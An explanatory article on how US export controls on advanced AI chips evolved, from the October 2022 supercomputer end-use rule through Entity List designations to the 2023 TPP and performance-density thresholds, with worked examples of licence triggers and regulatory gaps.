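# From supercomputer end-use controls to data center authorization: how US export rules came to govern sites of AI computing

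## How export licences reach a computing site

US export controls on AI hardware require companies to get the government's permission before sending advanced chips, or the servers that hold them, to certain countries or customers abroad, or for certain uses there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and range from machine tools to encryption software. Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

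For most goods, whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is and which country it is going to. Since October 2022, permission to export AI chips has increasingly depended on who owns the building where they will run, how the owner secures it, and which companies use its computing power.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR apply to "items", which BIS defines as commodities, software and technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS has jurisdiction over all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some items made abroad. Items under its jurisdiction that are not on its control list are classified as EAR99. An ordinary power cable, for example, is EAR99 and can go almost anywhere without paperwork. An item being "subject to the EAR" therefore means only that BIS could require a licence for it.

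An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The third regulated event, a transfer (in-country), is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a Norwegian operator sells a hall full of servers to another firm, the sale is a transfer even though the servers stay in place. US rules can therefore apply to a chip for years after delivery.

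US export rules cover commodities, software and technology, and rented computing power is none of these. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), notes that BIS has historically not counted it as an export when a foreign customer uses software on a US server without downloading anything. A rule about who may use a data center therefore has to take the form of a condition on the shipment or transfer of the chips.

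An exporter that needs a licence may still be granted one. BIS publishes a review policy for each licence requirement, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though sellers still had to apply. Some shipments need no application because they fall under a standing "license exception" or because the recipient holds validated end-user status, a form of advance approval.

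### One shipment, four triggers

Under the chip rules in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs no licence to ship 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, from California to a data center outside Oslo if a Norwegian company owns the site and all its customers are Norwegian. Changing one of these facts could create the need for a licence.

Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the item. BIS classifies AI chips like the H100 under entry 3A090 of its control list, and the computers built around them chiefly under 4A090. Both are "advanced computing items". The servers in the Oslo case count as such items because they contain H100s. If they had ordinary office processors instead, the licence requirements for advanced computing items would not apply. Even with H100s, the classification leads to a licence requirement only in combination with a place, a recipient or a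 use.

If the same servers go to a Malaysian-owned data center near Kuala Lumpur, the seller needs a licence, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. Malaysia is one of five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement in November 2026 because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes an exclusion for recipients with US headquarters, provided the seller reports the transaction.

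Suppose the buyer in Oslo is instead the Norwegian subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The servers and the address are the same, but the seller needs a licence again because the end user has changed. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement covers entities whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country, even when the entities themselves are elsewhere.

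In the last version, the owner is still Norwegian but uses the machines differently. The advice to exporters in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) is that "the ultimate end-use of your item cannot be a bad end-use," and BIS decides by rule which uses are bad. One such use, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is in a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China. If the Oslo operator plans to rent the servers to a Beijing AI developer, and the seller knows it, the seller needs a licence. If the operator signs that customer two years after delivery, the operator needs one, because the end use has changed within the country. A control on end users alone would miss the Beijing company, because it never owns a chip and appears on no shipping document.

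### What an exporter has to know

An exporter needs a licence to send a listed item from the United States to a restricted country, whatever the exporter believes. But the end-use controls on chips apply only where a party to the transaction has "knowledge" of the use. The word has a wider meaning in law than in everyday use, covering both certainty and what BIS calls "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A post on the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement describes the high-probability test as an equal alternative to actual knowledge.

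The seller in the Oslo shipment therefore cannot avoid liability by not asking who will use the machines. Suppose the buyer is a two-month-old company with no customers in Norway, and a Chinese cloud firm is paying its deposits. A seller who notices this and ships anyway may well have "knowledge" in the legal sense, even if nobody has told the seller who the final user is. How much checking is enough is a matter of judgement, and it becomes harder to judge the further removed the final user is from the sale.

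### Lists, country groups and goods made abroad

The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A section of the 2018 act lets BIS list foreign persons it considers a threat to US national security and foreign policy. For most listed organizations, the licence requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including power cables. Some entries have a numbered footnote that adds restrictions. Footnote 4, for example, extends the requirement to a wide range of goods made outside the United States. The list applies to organizations by name, so a legally separate subsidiary can fall outside it. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap by covering any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. It then suspended the change, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues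 the suspension through 10 January 2027.

Country groups let BIS write a rule for many destinations at once. The agency sorts countries into groups such as A:5, D:1 and D:5, and a country can belong to several. Each D group covers a particular concern. D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules list it separately. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip controls beyond China to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners. The November 2026 rule also uses the D groups and adds its five countries by name.

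The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some chips made abroad, such as the H100, which is made in Taiwan. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia never touches US soil, but it is still subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. BIS counts testing equipment as essential, so one machine of US design on the production line can be enough. There are several such rules, and each pairs this test of origin with a second test of where the item is going or who will use it. For advanced computing items, the second test is now almost always met, because it covers any destination in the world. For goods bound for supercomputers, it is still narrow, and the exporter must have knowledge that the item will serve a supercomputer in China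 or Macau. BIS has jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip that meets both tests, just as it does over one made in Arizona, and the four triggers then determine whether anyone needs a licence.

### Precision, petaflops and TPP

BIS needs a numerical measure to separate advanced chips from ordinary ones. Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of digits. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7 and a 16-bit number about 3. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions often need 64 bits because small rounding errors build up. Neural networks tolerate far more rounding error, so developers train them largely with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

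A petaflops is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. A figure in petaflops is hard to interpret without the precision, because an H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, nearly thirty times as many. The legal definition of a supercomputer therefore sets separate thresholds of 100 petaflops for 64-bit work and 200 for 32-bit work.

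For chips BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, which folds speed and precision into one figure:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

For the H100 at 8 bits, this gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast but each number is twice as long, so the result is the same. At 64 bits the result is about 4,300, but the highest one counts. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's score from rising or falling merely because its designer moved to shorter numbers.

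The licensing instructions, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the regulations, require applicants to add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment. The 800 H100s bound for Oslo total about 12.7 million, slightly above the 12 million at which the end-use control on serving Chinese companies begins, according to Morrison Foerster.

TPP measures peak speed, not work done. An H100 in a warehouse has the same TPP as one in its fourth month of training a model. Even a busy chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and large training runs often reach less than half of the theoretical peak. TPP also doesn't account for how long chips are used. Twelve million TPP is the same quantity in a licence application whether the chips run for a weekend or a year, though a year allows more than a hundred times as much computation.

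### Why large models need large sites

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. If a run takes 10^26 operations, one H100 working at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 8,000 years to finish it. 25,000 H100s would need just under four months, provided they can work as one machine.

That proviso is why the chips are kept close together. In each training step, every chip or small group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips must then combine their results before the next step can begin. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes. A single 400-gigabit line between two cities would take 40 seconds to carry it, which may be longer than the calculation, and training repeats this step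 many thousands of times. Inside one building, thousands of short, fast links share the load. Memory is another reason to keep the chips together, because an H100 holds 80 gigabytes and the parameters alone would fill 25 of them, before any of the working data that training needs. Developers can spread a run over several sites if they lay enough fiber between them or let the sites exchange results less often, but this costs more money or makes training less efficient. Large runs have therefore stayed in one site or a few.

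A large AI computing site is hard to hide and fairly easy to describe in a legal document. At up to 700 watts each, 25,000 H100s draw up to 17.5 megawatts, excluding cooling, or about as much as 14,000 American homes. The site also has an address, an owner, a grid connection and delivery records. A licence can name the site, cap the number of chips in it and require its operator to report. BIS has explicitly tied its rules to the scale of computing involved. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary of an earlier BIS rule by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, refers to the large clusters of chips "necessary to train" the most advanced models.

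A licensing officer can learn much less about what the chips are used for. The same racks can train a model and later run it for users, with no change to the building, the owner or the TPP. In its November 2026 rule, BIS targeted computing power on a scale that allows either "training or running" of advanced models, without trying to separate the two.

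## The October 2022 rule on Chinese supercomputers

Before October 2022, BIS restricted exports to Chinese supercomputers by putting the organizations that built and ran them on the Entity List. These restrictions covered only organizations the agency had identified, and they did not apply to most goods made outside the United States. The October 2022 rule added a control based on the supercomputer, so a seller could need a licence even when no party to the sale was on the Entity List.

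### Listing the builders by name, 2015 to 2021

BIS listed the first four organizations in February 2015: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) said that NUDT had used US-origin processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The government believed both machines were serving "nuclear explosive activities". From then on, sellers needed a licence to send the four organizations anything subject to the EAR, although BIS said it would judge applications case by case. According to China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*, an Intel spokesman said the company had been refused a licence the previous autumn to supply the projects with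 more chips.

In June 2019 BIS added five suppliers to the Entity List: the computer maker Sugon, three chip companies tied to it by ownership, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (BIS, 2019) described Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three organizations leading China's development of exascale computing. An exascale machine performs 10^18 calculations per second, a thousand times the petascale level, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute.

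BIS added seven more entities in April 2021. Four were national supercomputing centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three, including Tianjin Phytium, designed processors. The official reason, as quoted by the defence publisher Janes, was that the seven were "building supercomputers used by China's military actors" and supporting weapons programs. One of the seven hosted the world's fourth most powerful supercomputer at the time, according to ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*.

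These listings may have made NUDT's work slower or more expensive, but they evidently didn't stop it. After it was listed in 2015, NUDT went on buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, from four addresses that BIS had not listed. Its entry grew from one address in 2015 to eight, plus three aliases, by October 2022. In 2019, BIS still counted NUDT among the three leaders.

A second weakness involved parts made abroad. In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, BIS (2022) acknowledged that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States and that conventional controls would do little to restrict them. If a listed Chinese designer ordered processors from a factory in Taiwan, the finished chips were often not subject to the EAR, in which case the listing had no effect on the order.

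### What counts as a supercomputer

BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022. It gave military reasons, including the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons and faster battlefield decisions. It also cited AI surveillance and China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The chip and supercomputer provisions took effect on 21 October. Companies later complained about the short notice, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

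The rule defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or at least 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less.

According to a note to the definition, BIS based the volume on a rack measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet. The envelope holds exactly 400 of these racks on 6,400 square feet of floor. It may include the empty space between racks and extend to adjacent floors. Another note describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores and heavy power and cooling needs. When one company asked whether this note added another legal test, BIS said it did not.

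The definition does not depend on who owns the machine or what it computes. A weather service in Shanghai, a weapons laboratory in Mianyang and an American company in Beijing can all have a supercomputer in the legal sense if their machines are large enough.

### The licence requirement in § 744.23

BIS placed the licence requirement in a new section of the EAR, § 744.23. It applies when a seller knows, in the broad legal sense, that an item will be used for a supercomputer that is in China or destined for it.

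The item must be a chip, a computer, or an assembly or component of a computer, and it must fall under one of several listed classifications. These cover even basic products. Entry 3A991 includes any microprocessor with a clock rate above 25 megahertz, a speed that desktop processors passed around 1990. Entry 5A992 covers mass-market products with encryption, such as an ordinary laptop. Sellers could previously ship such goods to most destinations, including China, without a licence unless the buyer was on a list or had military ties.

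The supercomputer provisions do not apply to a power cable or a cooling pump, because neither is a chip or a computer. A cable bound for the Guangzhou center still needs a licence, because the center is on the Entity List. The same section of the EAR contains a wider control for factories in China that make advanced chips, which requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR.

The covered uses include developing, producing, installing, operating, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer. They also include building an item into a component that will end up in a supercomputer. BIS later gave the example of a chip that goes into a server that goes into a supercomputer. In that case, the chip maker can need a licence to sell to the server maker.

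Because repair is on the list, the rule also applied to machines that China had finished years earlier. No license exception is available, even for spare parts. A commenter asked BIS to allow exceptions for equipment that had reached China lawfully before October 2022. BIS refused, saying that parts keep existing machines running and that it no longer supported the use of those machines. A Chinese center also needs a license to send a server out to a repair shop, because BIS interprets "transfer" to include this as a change of end user.

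BIS reviews licence applications under the supercomputer provisions with a presumption of denial. The rule's preamble described a more lenient, case-by-case review for some foreign-owned companies in China, but the regulation limits that review to chip factories, so an American company with a supercomputer in Beijing also faces the presumption of denial. BIS expected the supercomputer provisions to produce five additional licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new chip and computer classifications. Because BIS expected so few applications, the provisions look like a ban in practice, although they are written as a licence requirement.

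BIS can also apply the section by notifying a company that a particular sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a supercomputer. If it does so by telephone, it must follow up in writing within two working days. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that in late August, Nvidia and AMD, the two main US designers of AI chips, received notices of this kind limiting their exports.

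### How this differed from the chip control

The October 2022 rule also created entry 3A090, the classification for advanced AI chips. The entry originally covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and whose speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800. This product was the forerunner of TPP. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, met both conditions. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives 4,992.

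An A100 therefore needed a licence for any buyer in China, for any purpose. A common server processor scores far below 4,800, and a seller could ship it to a hotel-booking company in Chengdu without a licence. If the seller knew that the same processor was going into a 120-petaflops supercomputer in that city, it needed a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse.

This made it harder to escape the supercomputer provisions by redesigning a chip. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which took it out of 3A090. The provisions still covered an A800 going into a supercomputer, because the chip fell under one of the lower classifications on the list.

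A commenter objected that a standard laptop could need a licence if somebody "used" it in a supercomputer. BIS did not dispute this, but replied that the definition gives clear technical parameters for the machines of concern. It also said that networking equipment for a supercomputer maker's office network falls outside the section if it plays no part in developing, producing or running the machine. Selling a supercomputer is not in itself a listed use, according to BIS, though a reseller who knows of a violation can be liable for taking part in it. BIS's answer on stand-alone data storage is hard to follow because BIS says in one sentence that the equipment is not a computer or a component of one, and in the next that it counts as a component for the purposes of the section.

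### Goods made abroad, and the 28 organizations

Two new foreign direct product rules covered parts made outside the United States. The supercomputer rule applies when an item meets the usual test of origin and there is knowledge that it will be used for a supercomputer in China.

Suppose a Taiwanese company makes a server processor on American equipment and sells it to an assembler in Shenzhen. If the company knows that the assembler's servers are going into a supercomputer in Jinan, the processor is subject to the EAR and needs a licence. If the company doesn't know this, the EAR may not apply and BIS may have no authority over the sale. A part made in the United States is subject to the EAR either way, so knowledge affects only whether the seller needs a licence.

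The other rule depends on names. BIS attached a new footnote 4 to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, and it added more from December 2022. The 28 included all 16 of the supercomputing organizations listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021. Among the other 12 were the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, along with three universities that have military ties. (BIS described the whole group as listed between 2015 and 2021, but its own table dates one university's entry to 2001 and that of a missile-industry institute to August 2022.)

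Foreign-made goods whose design or manufacture depends on the specified US technology need a licence if a footnote 4 organization is a party to the transaction, for instance as buyer or end user. They also need one if they will go into a part or piece of equipment that the organization makes, buys or orders. These requirements apply even if the goods are not intended for a supercomputer, so they can cover a Korean network card for an ordinary Sugon office server.

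BIS reads footnote 4 broadly. A commenter described an unlisted company that buys components from a footnote 4 organization, adds a foreign-made part and sells the result to customers unconnected with the list. BIS answered that the foreign part still needs a licence, because adding it continues the listed organization's production process. If a listed organization merely owns shares in one of the companies or profits from the deal, BIS said that whether it counts as a party depends on the facts, and invited companies to ask.

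Foreign manufacturers reasonably complained that the new rules were a burden to apply. A manufacturer in Malaysia, for example, has to know where its own tools came from, who its customers' customers are and what those customers are building. One commenter expected many foreign companies to break the rules out of ignorance. Another predicted that they would redesign their products to avoid US technology, and asked BIS to confine the rules to goods that already needed a licence for China. BIS agreed that the burden had grown but declined to narrow the rules, arguing that low-level parts can still matter to a supercomputer. It also pointed out that a company can stop its analysis as soon as it finds that one of the rules' conditions is not met.

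### How many AI chips make a supercomputer

According to Nvidia's data sheets, an A100 performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Reaching the threshold of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) therefore takes 100,000 / 9.7, or 10,310 A100s. It takes 2,942 H100s, which each perform 34 trillion.

Both chips also contain matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. These circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, raising the 64-bit speed to 19.5 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 67 trillion for the H100 and cutting the number of chips needed by about half.

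For 32-bit inputs, the matrix units use a format called TensorFloat-32, which drops the last 13 bits of each number before multiplying. This makes them much faster. The A100 can perform 156 trillion operations per second in this format, and the H100 about 495 trillion.

| Threshold and method | A100 chips | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 petaflops at 64-bit, without matrix units | 10,310 | 2,942 |
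| 100 petaflops at 64-bit, with matrix units | 5,129 | 1,493 |
| 200 petaflops at 32-bit, without matrix units | 10,257 | 2,986 |
| 200 petaflops at 32-bit, with TensorFloat-32 | 1,283 | 405 |

A Chinese operator reaches the threshold with 405 H100s or with nearly 3,000, depending on the method, which the definition does not specify. The 64-bit matrix units probably count, since "maximum theoretical" suggests the highest speed the hardware can reach, and BIS explicitly included matrix operations in the technical notes to 3A090. TensorFloat-32 is more doubtful. The definition refers to "single-precision", which is the name of a specific 32-bit format, and in TensorFloat-32 the matrix units multiply with only 19 of the bits.

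A cluster of 2,000 H100s qualifies as a supercomputer only if its matrix units are counted, which raises its 64-bit performance from 68 to 134 petaflops. Its 32-bit performance without them, 134 petaflops, is also too low to qualify. Running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, the cluster could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in just under five months.

The A100s and H100s themselves always need a licence for China under 3A090, regardless of these counts. Reaching the threshold changes how the rules treat everything else in the room. Suppose an operator had installed 6,000 A100s before October 2022. If the matrix units count, the operator had a supercomputer on 21 October, and from that day its suppliers needed a licence for each replacement processor and each new server. With 4,000 A100s, and not counting TensorFloat-32 performance, it could go on buying ordinary parts.

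### The volume limit

Any large enough collection of computers, such as the office machines of a big city, adds up to 100 petaflops. BIS needed a way to distinguish a single machine from many separate ones, and the volume limit provides one. The agency didn't explain the limit this way, but the explanation is consistent with its answer on "closely coupled" cores. BIS meant cores that work in parallel "in the same location" over a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, not computers connected over long distances through the internet.

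In practice, the limit is on computing density. A system meets the 64-bit threshold if some part of it provides 100 petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet, or about 2.4 trillion operations per second per cubic foot. An operator can't avoid the threshold by building a bigger hall at the same density, because 400 of its racks would still meet it.

An operator can stay below the 64-bit threshold by spreading out the hardware, at least with older chips. A server with eight A100s delivers 156 trillion 64-bit operations per second using matrix units. With one such server in each of BIS's 104-cubic-foot rack spaces, the 400 racks that fit in the rule's volume reach only 62 petaflops, so the hall stays below the threshold however long it is. Many data centers could not have powered much more than one such server per rack. With H100s, the operator would have to leave more than half the rack spaces empty,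 which would be expensive.

Spreading a cluster over several buildings is more promising. For example, ten buildings on one campus might each hold 1,400 H100s. Each building would reach about 94 petaflops at 64 bits, even with matrix units, so none would be a supercomputer on its own unless TensorFloat-32 counts. If the fiber between the buildings is fast enough for all 14,000 chips to train as one machine, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about seven months.

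It is unclear whether the campus as a whole is a supercomputer. BIS addressed only computers connected over the internet and racks in one room, and the campus is more tightly connected than the first and more scattered than the second. It is also unclear what shape the envelope can take. At four servers per rack, the racks in all ten buildings would occupy around 46,000 cubic feet, so an envelope fitted tightly around the racks of eight buildings would stay within the limit and contain about 750 petaflops. An envelope shaped like an ordinary room could contain only one building.

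### A scientific measure applied to AI

The thresholds make sense for supercomputers used in weapons design and weather forecasting, but the definition leaves out the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that makes up most AI training. It takes 1,493 H100s to reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits using their matrix units, and the same chips can reach about 1,480 petaflops at 16 bits.

The mismatch mattered little for Nvidia's data center chips of 2022, which were fast at every precision. A hall of 25,000 H100s would pass the threshold by any measure. But a chip designed only for AI can omit most of the 64-bit and 32-bit circuits. Suppose a hypothetical chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about the same as an H100, but only 10 trillion at 32 bits and none at 64. If the envelope holds 400 racks of 32 chips each, its 12,800 chips provide 12,800 petaflops for AI work but only 128 petaflops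 at 32 bits. The definition requires 200 at 32 bits, so a hall filled at that density would not legally be a supercomputer, whatever its size.

3A090 would apply to such a chip if BIS had jurisdiction over it and the chip's links were fast enough. The gap matters more for a machine built around AI chips that China designs and makes itself, because BIS has little direct control over those chips. Under § 744.23, BIS can still control the foreign server processors and other computer parts that go in beside them, but only if the finished machine meets the definition. In October 2023, BIS changed 3A090 to use TPP, a measure that gives full weight to low-precision work, but it left the supercomputer thresholds at 64-bit and 32-bit precision.

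### What a seller can find out

The rule depends on the seller knowing what the customer is building. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese computer installation may be under the threshold when the seller ships, and the operator may then quietly add parts from other suppliers until it is over. An end-use statement signed at the time of sale does not cover that upgrade, so a careful exporter would have to collect a new statement from every computer site in China for every transaction, whatever its size. The commenter asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers instead.

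BIS said it would keep adding supercomputer organizations to the Entity List as it identified them. In the meantime, it expected sellers to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business and to look at public sources, market data and the product's capabilities. It encouraged end-use statements but did not expect sellers to get one from every computer user in China.

This standard is workable for a seller of 2,000 servers to a national laboratory, but much weaker for a distributor who sells forty at a time to a reseller in Shenzhen. It also brings BIS back to the method it had used since 2015, because a name on the Entity List is still the clearest warning a seller can get.

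Another commenter pointed out that a Chinese customer could rent time on a large machine in another country, possibly the United States, without importing any chips. Better information about the buyer would not solve this problem. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do, and it asked cloud companies for suggestions. Section 744.23 applied to supercomputers based on their location, so it did not cover a Chinese company's use of a machine in Frankfurt.

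## Named companies, headquarters and more countries, December 2022 to October 2023

In December 2022 BIS added the footnote 4 designation to Chinese organizations that it associated with AI chips, including companies that might design replacements for the chips China could no longer buy. In October 2023 it extended its controls to Chinese companies that ran American chips in data centers abroad. Licence requirements then depended on a data center's owner as well as its location, and they covered many more countries.

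### The 36 additions of December 2022

BIS added 36 organizations to the Entity List on 16 December 2022, ten weeks after it released the supercomputer rule. All but one were in China. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide on additions by majority vote and on removals by unanimous vote. To add an organization, they need "reasonable cause to believe" that it is acting against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence to supply any of the 36 with anything subject to the EAR.

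The Federal Register notice *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) describes 21 of the 36 as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips that are, or have close ties to, government organizations supporting the Chinese military. BIS's formal reason for listing them was that they had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items to support China's military modernization. BIS gave all 21 footnote 4, which it had previously applied only to the supercomputing, AI and university entries of October 2022.

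Ten of the 21 have Cambricon in their names, after the Beijing company that designs AI chips for data centers and smaller devices. Another seven belong to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. The 21 also include the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Cambricon's founders had worked. BIS published no evidence about individual organizations, and its description fits some better than others. Cambricon sells AI chips, but CETC's 28th Institute is known mainly for military command systems and air traffic control.

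The other 15 had little to do with AI computing. BIS's press release *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) attributes seven of these listings to work such as modelling hypersonic flight and building the nose cones that protect missile radar. Two more organizations, including China's leading maker of lithography machines, had sought US items for military modernization. BIS listed one company for sending electronics to Iran for use in drones, and another over surveillance in Xinjiang and sales to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

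The remaining four included the large Chinese flash memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), its Japanese subsidiary and another company listed with it. BIS said it was concerned that YMTC's products might be diverted to companies already on the Entity List, such as Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. It did not accuse YMTC of supporting the military. YMTC had previously been on the Unverified List, which is for companies whose good faith BIS has been unable to check, but BIS said the new listing was unrelated to a blocked inspection.

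YMTC did not receive footnote 4. BIS gave no reason for the difference, but it may reflect what each kind of company needs to buy. YMTC runs its own factory and needs manufacturing equipment, much of it American and so already subject to the EAR. Cambricon has no factory, and its purchases from abroad are mainly finished chips.

### A chip designer and its foundry

Like Nvidia, Cambricon sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Its MLU290, an AI training chip introduced in 2021, performs 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives 4,096, below the 4,800 threshold of the October 2022 chip control. A foundry in Taiwan could therefore have made the MLU290 for an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence.

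An ordinary Entity List entry would have cut Cambricon off from American design software, but often not from chips made in Taiwan. Footnote 4 extends the controls to such chips when they meet two tests. Chips from practically every advanced foundry meet the first, the usual test of origin, because of the equipment used to make them, and Cambricon's role as buyer meets the second. The chips are therefore subject to the EAR, and the foundry needs a licence to ship them, which BIS presumes it will deny.

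Footnote 4 applies regardless of a chip's speed, so a tiny Cambricon processor for a security camera needs a licence on the same terms as the MLU290. It made less difference for chips that exceeded the October 2022 thresholds, because foreign foundries already needed a licence to send them to China.

Footnote 4 can also affect the foundry's suppliers, because it covers goods used to produce what a listed organization has ordered. Suppose a Japanese company makes the photomasks, the patterned plates the foundry uses to print Cambricon's design. If the masks themselves depend on the specified US technology and the company knows what they are for, it needs a licence to send them to Taiwan, even though it has no dealings with Cambricon.

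Footnote 4 applies to a foundry in Shanghai that uses American machines just as it does to the one in Taiwan, because handing over the chips is a transfer within China, which the rule also covers. But BIS has far fewer ways to detect or punish such a sale in China. The rule therefore gave Cambricon a strong reason to move its orders to Chinese foundries, even though their manufacturing was less advanced.

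Cambricon could also place an order through a new subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The order would escape footnote 4 unless the foundry knew, in the broad legal sense, that a listed Cambricon company was behind it. In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign that did not depend on the customer's name. If a company headquartered in China orders a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion), the foundry should assume the chip probably needs a licence until it establishes otherwise.

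### Companies or facilities?

Because footnote 4 began with supercomputing centers, the December 2022 additions can partly be read as a step from controlling chips to controlling the facilities where they run. For the 21 organizations, the controls now depended on who would receive or use an item, regardless of how powerful it was. Some of these organizations probably operated large computing sites. CETC Cloud and the Institute of Computing Technology are the most likely, and footnote 4 made it harder for them to equip a machine room with foreign network cards or processors.

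But BIS listed organizations, and many of them were designers. The entry for CETC Cloud gives 12 addresses in several cities, including a room on the fourteenth floor of a Beijing office block and a forest tourism park on an island near Shanghai. These addresses help sellers recognize the company but don't describe computing sites, and the entry doesn't give the number of chips or the power supply at any of them. A part for CETC Cloud needs a licence whether it is going into a training cluster or an office computer.

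An unlisted company could build a large data center without footnote 4 applying to it, although the existing supercomputer provisions might apply. If the company filled the building with Cambricon chips, BIS's broad reading of "production" could require a licence for foreign parts added to Cambricon's boards, but that requirement would attach to Cambricon's products rather than to the building.

BIS appears to have moved from restricting the AI chips China was buying to restricting the companies that could design substitutes. The timing fits, since BIS had just cut off China's access to the A100. The additions were end-user controls, and they gave BIS no new way to distinguish one computing site from another.

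### The chip thresholds of October 2023

BIS released its next major rule on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. Nvidia's A800, a chip with slowed links, had shown that the old thresholds were weak. BIS had also learned that some other uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models.

The new thresholds ignore link speed and use TPP together with a second measure:

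performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. BIS divided 3A090 into two categories. A chip belongs in 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The less powerful chips in 3A090.b have a density below 5.92. They need either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. (One of BIS's replies to commenters states that it kept the link-speed test, but the thresholds it sets out later in the same document do not include one.)

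Density matters because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer splits an A800, with a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,664, below 4,800, but its area is also a third of the original, so its density is still about 6.0 and it remains in 3A090.a. Four equal chips would fall outside 3A090.a because each would have a TPP of only 1,248, but the buyer would need four times as many chips, with more boards and cables to connect them.

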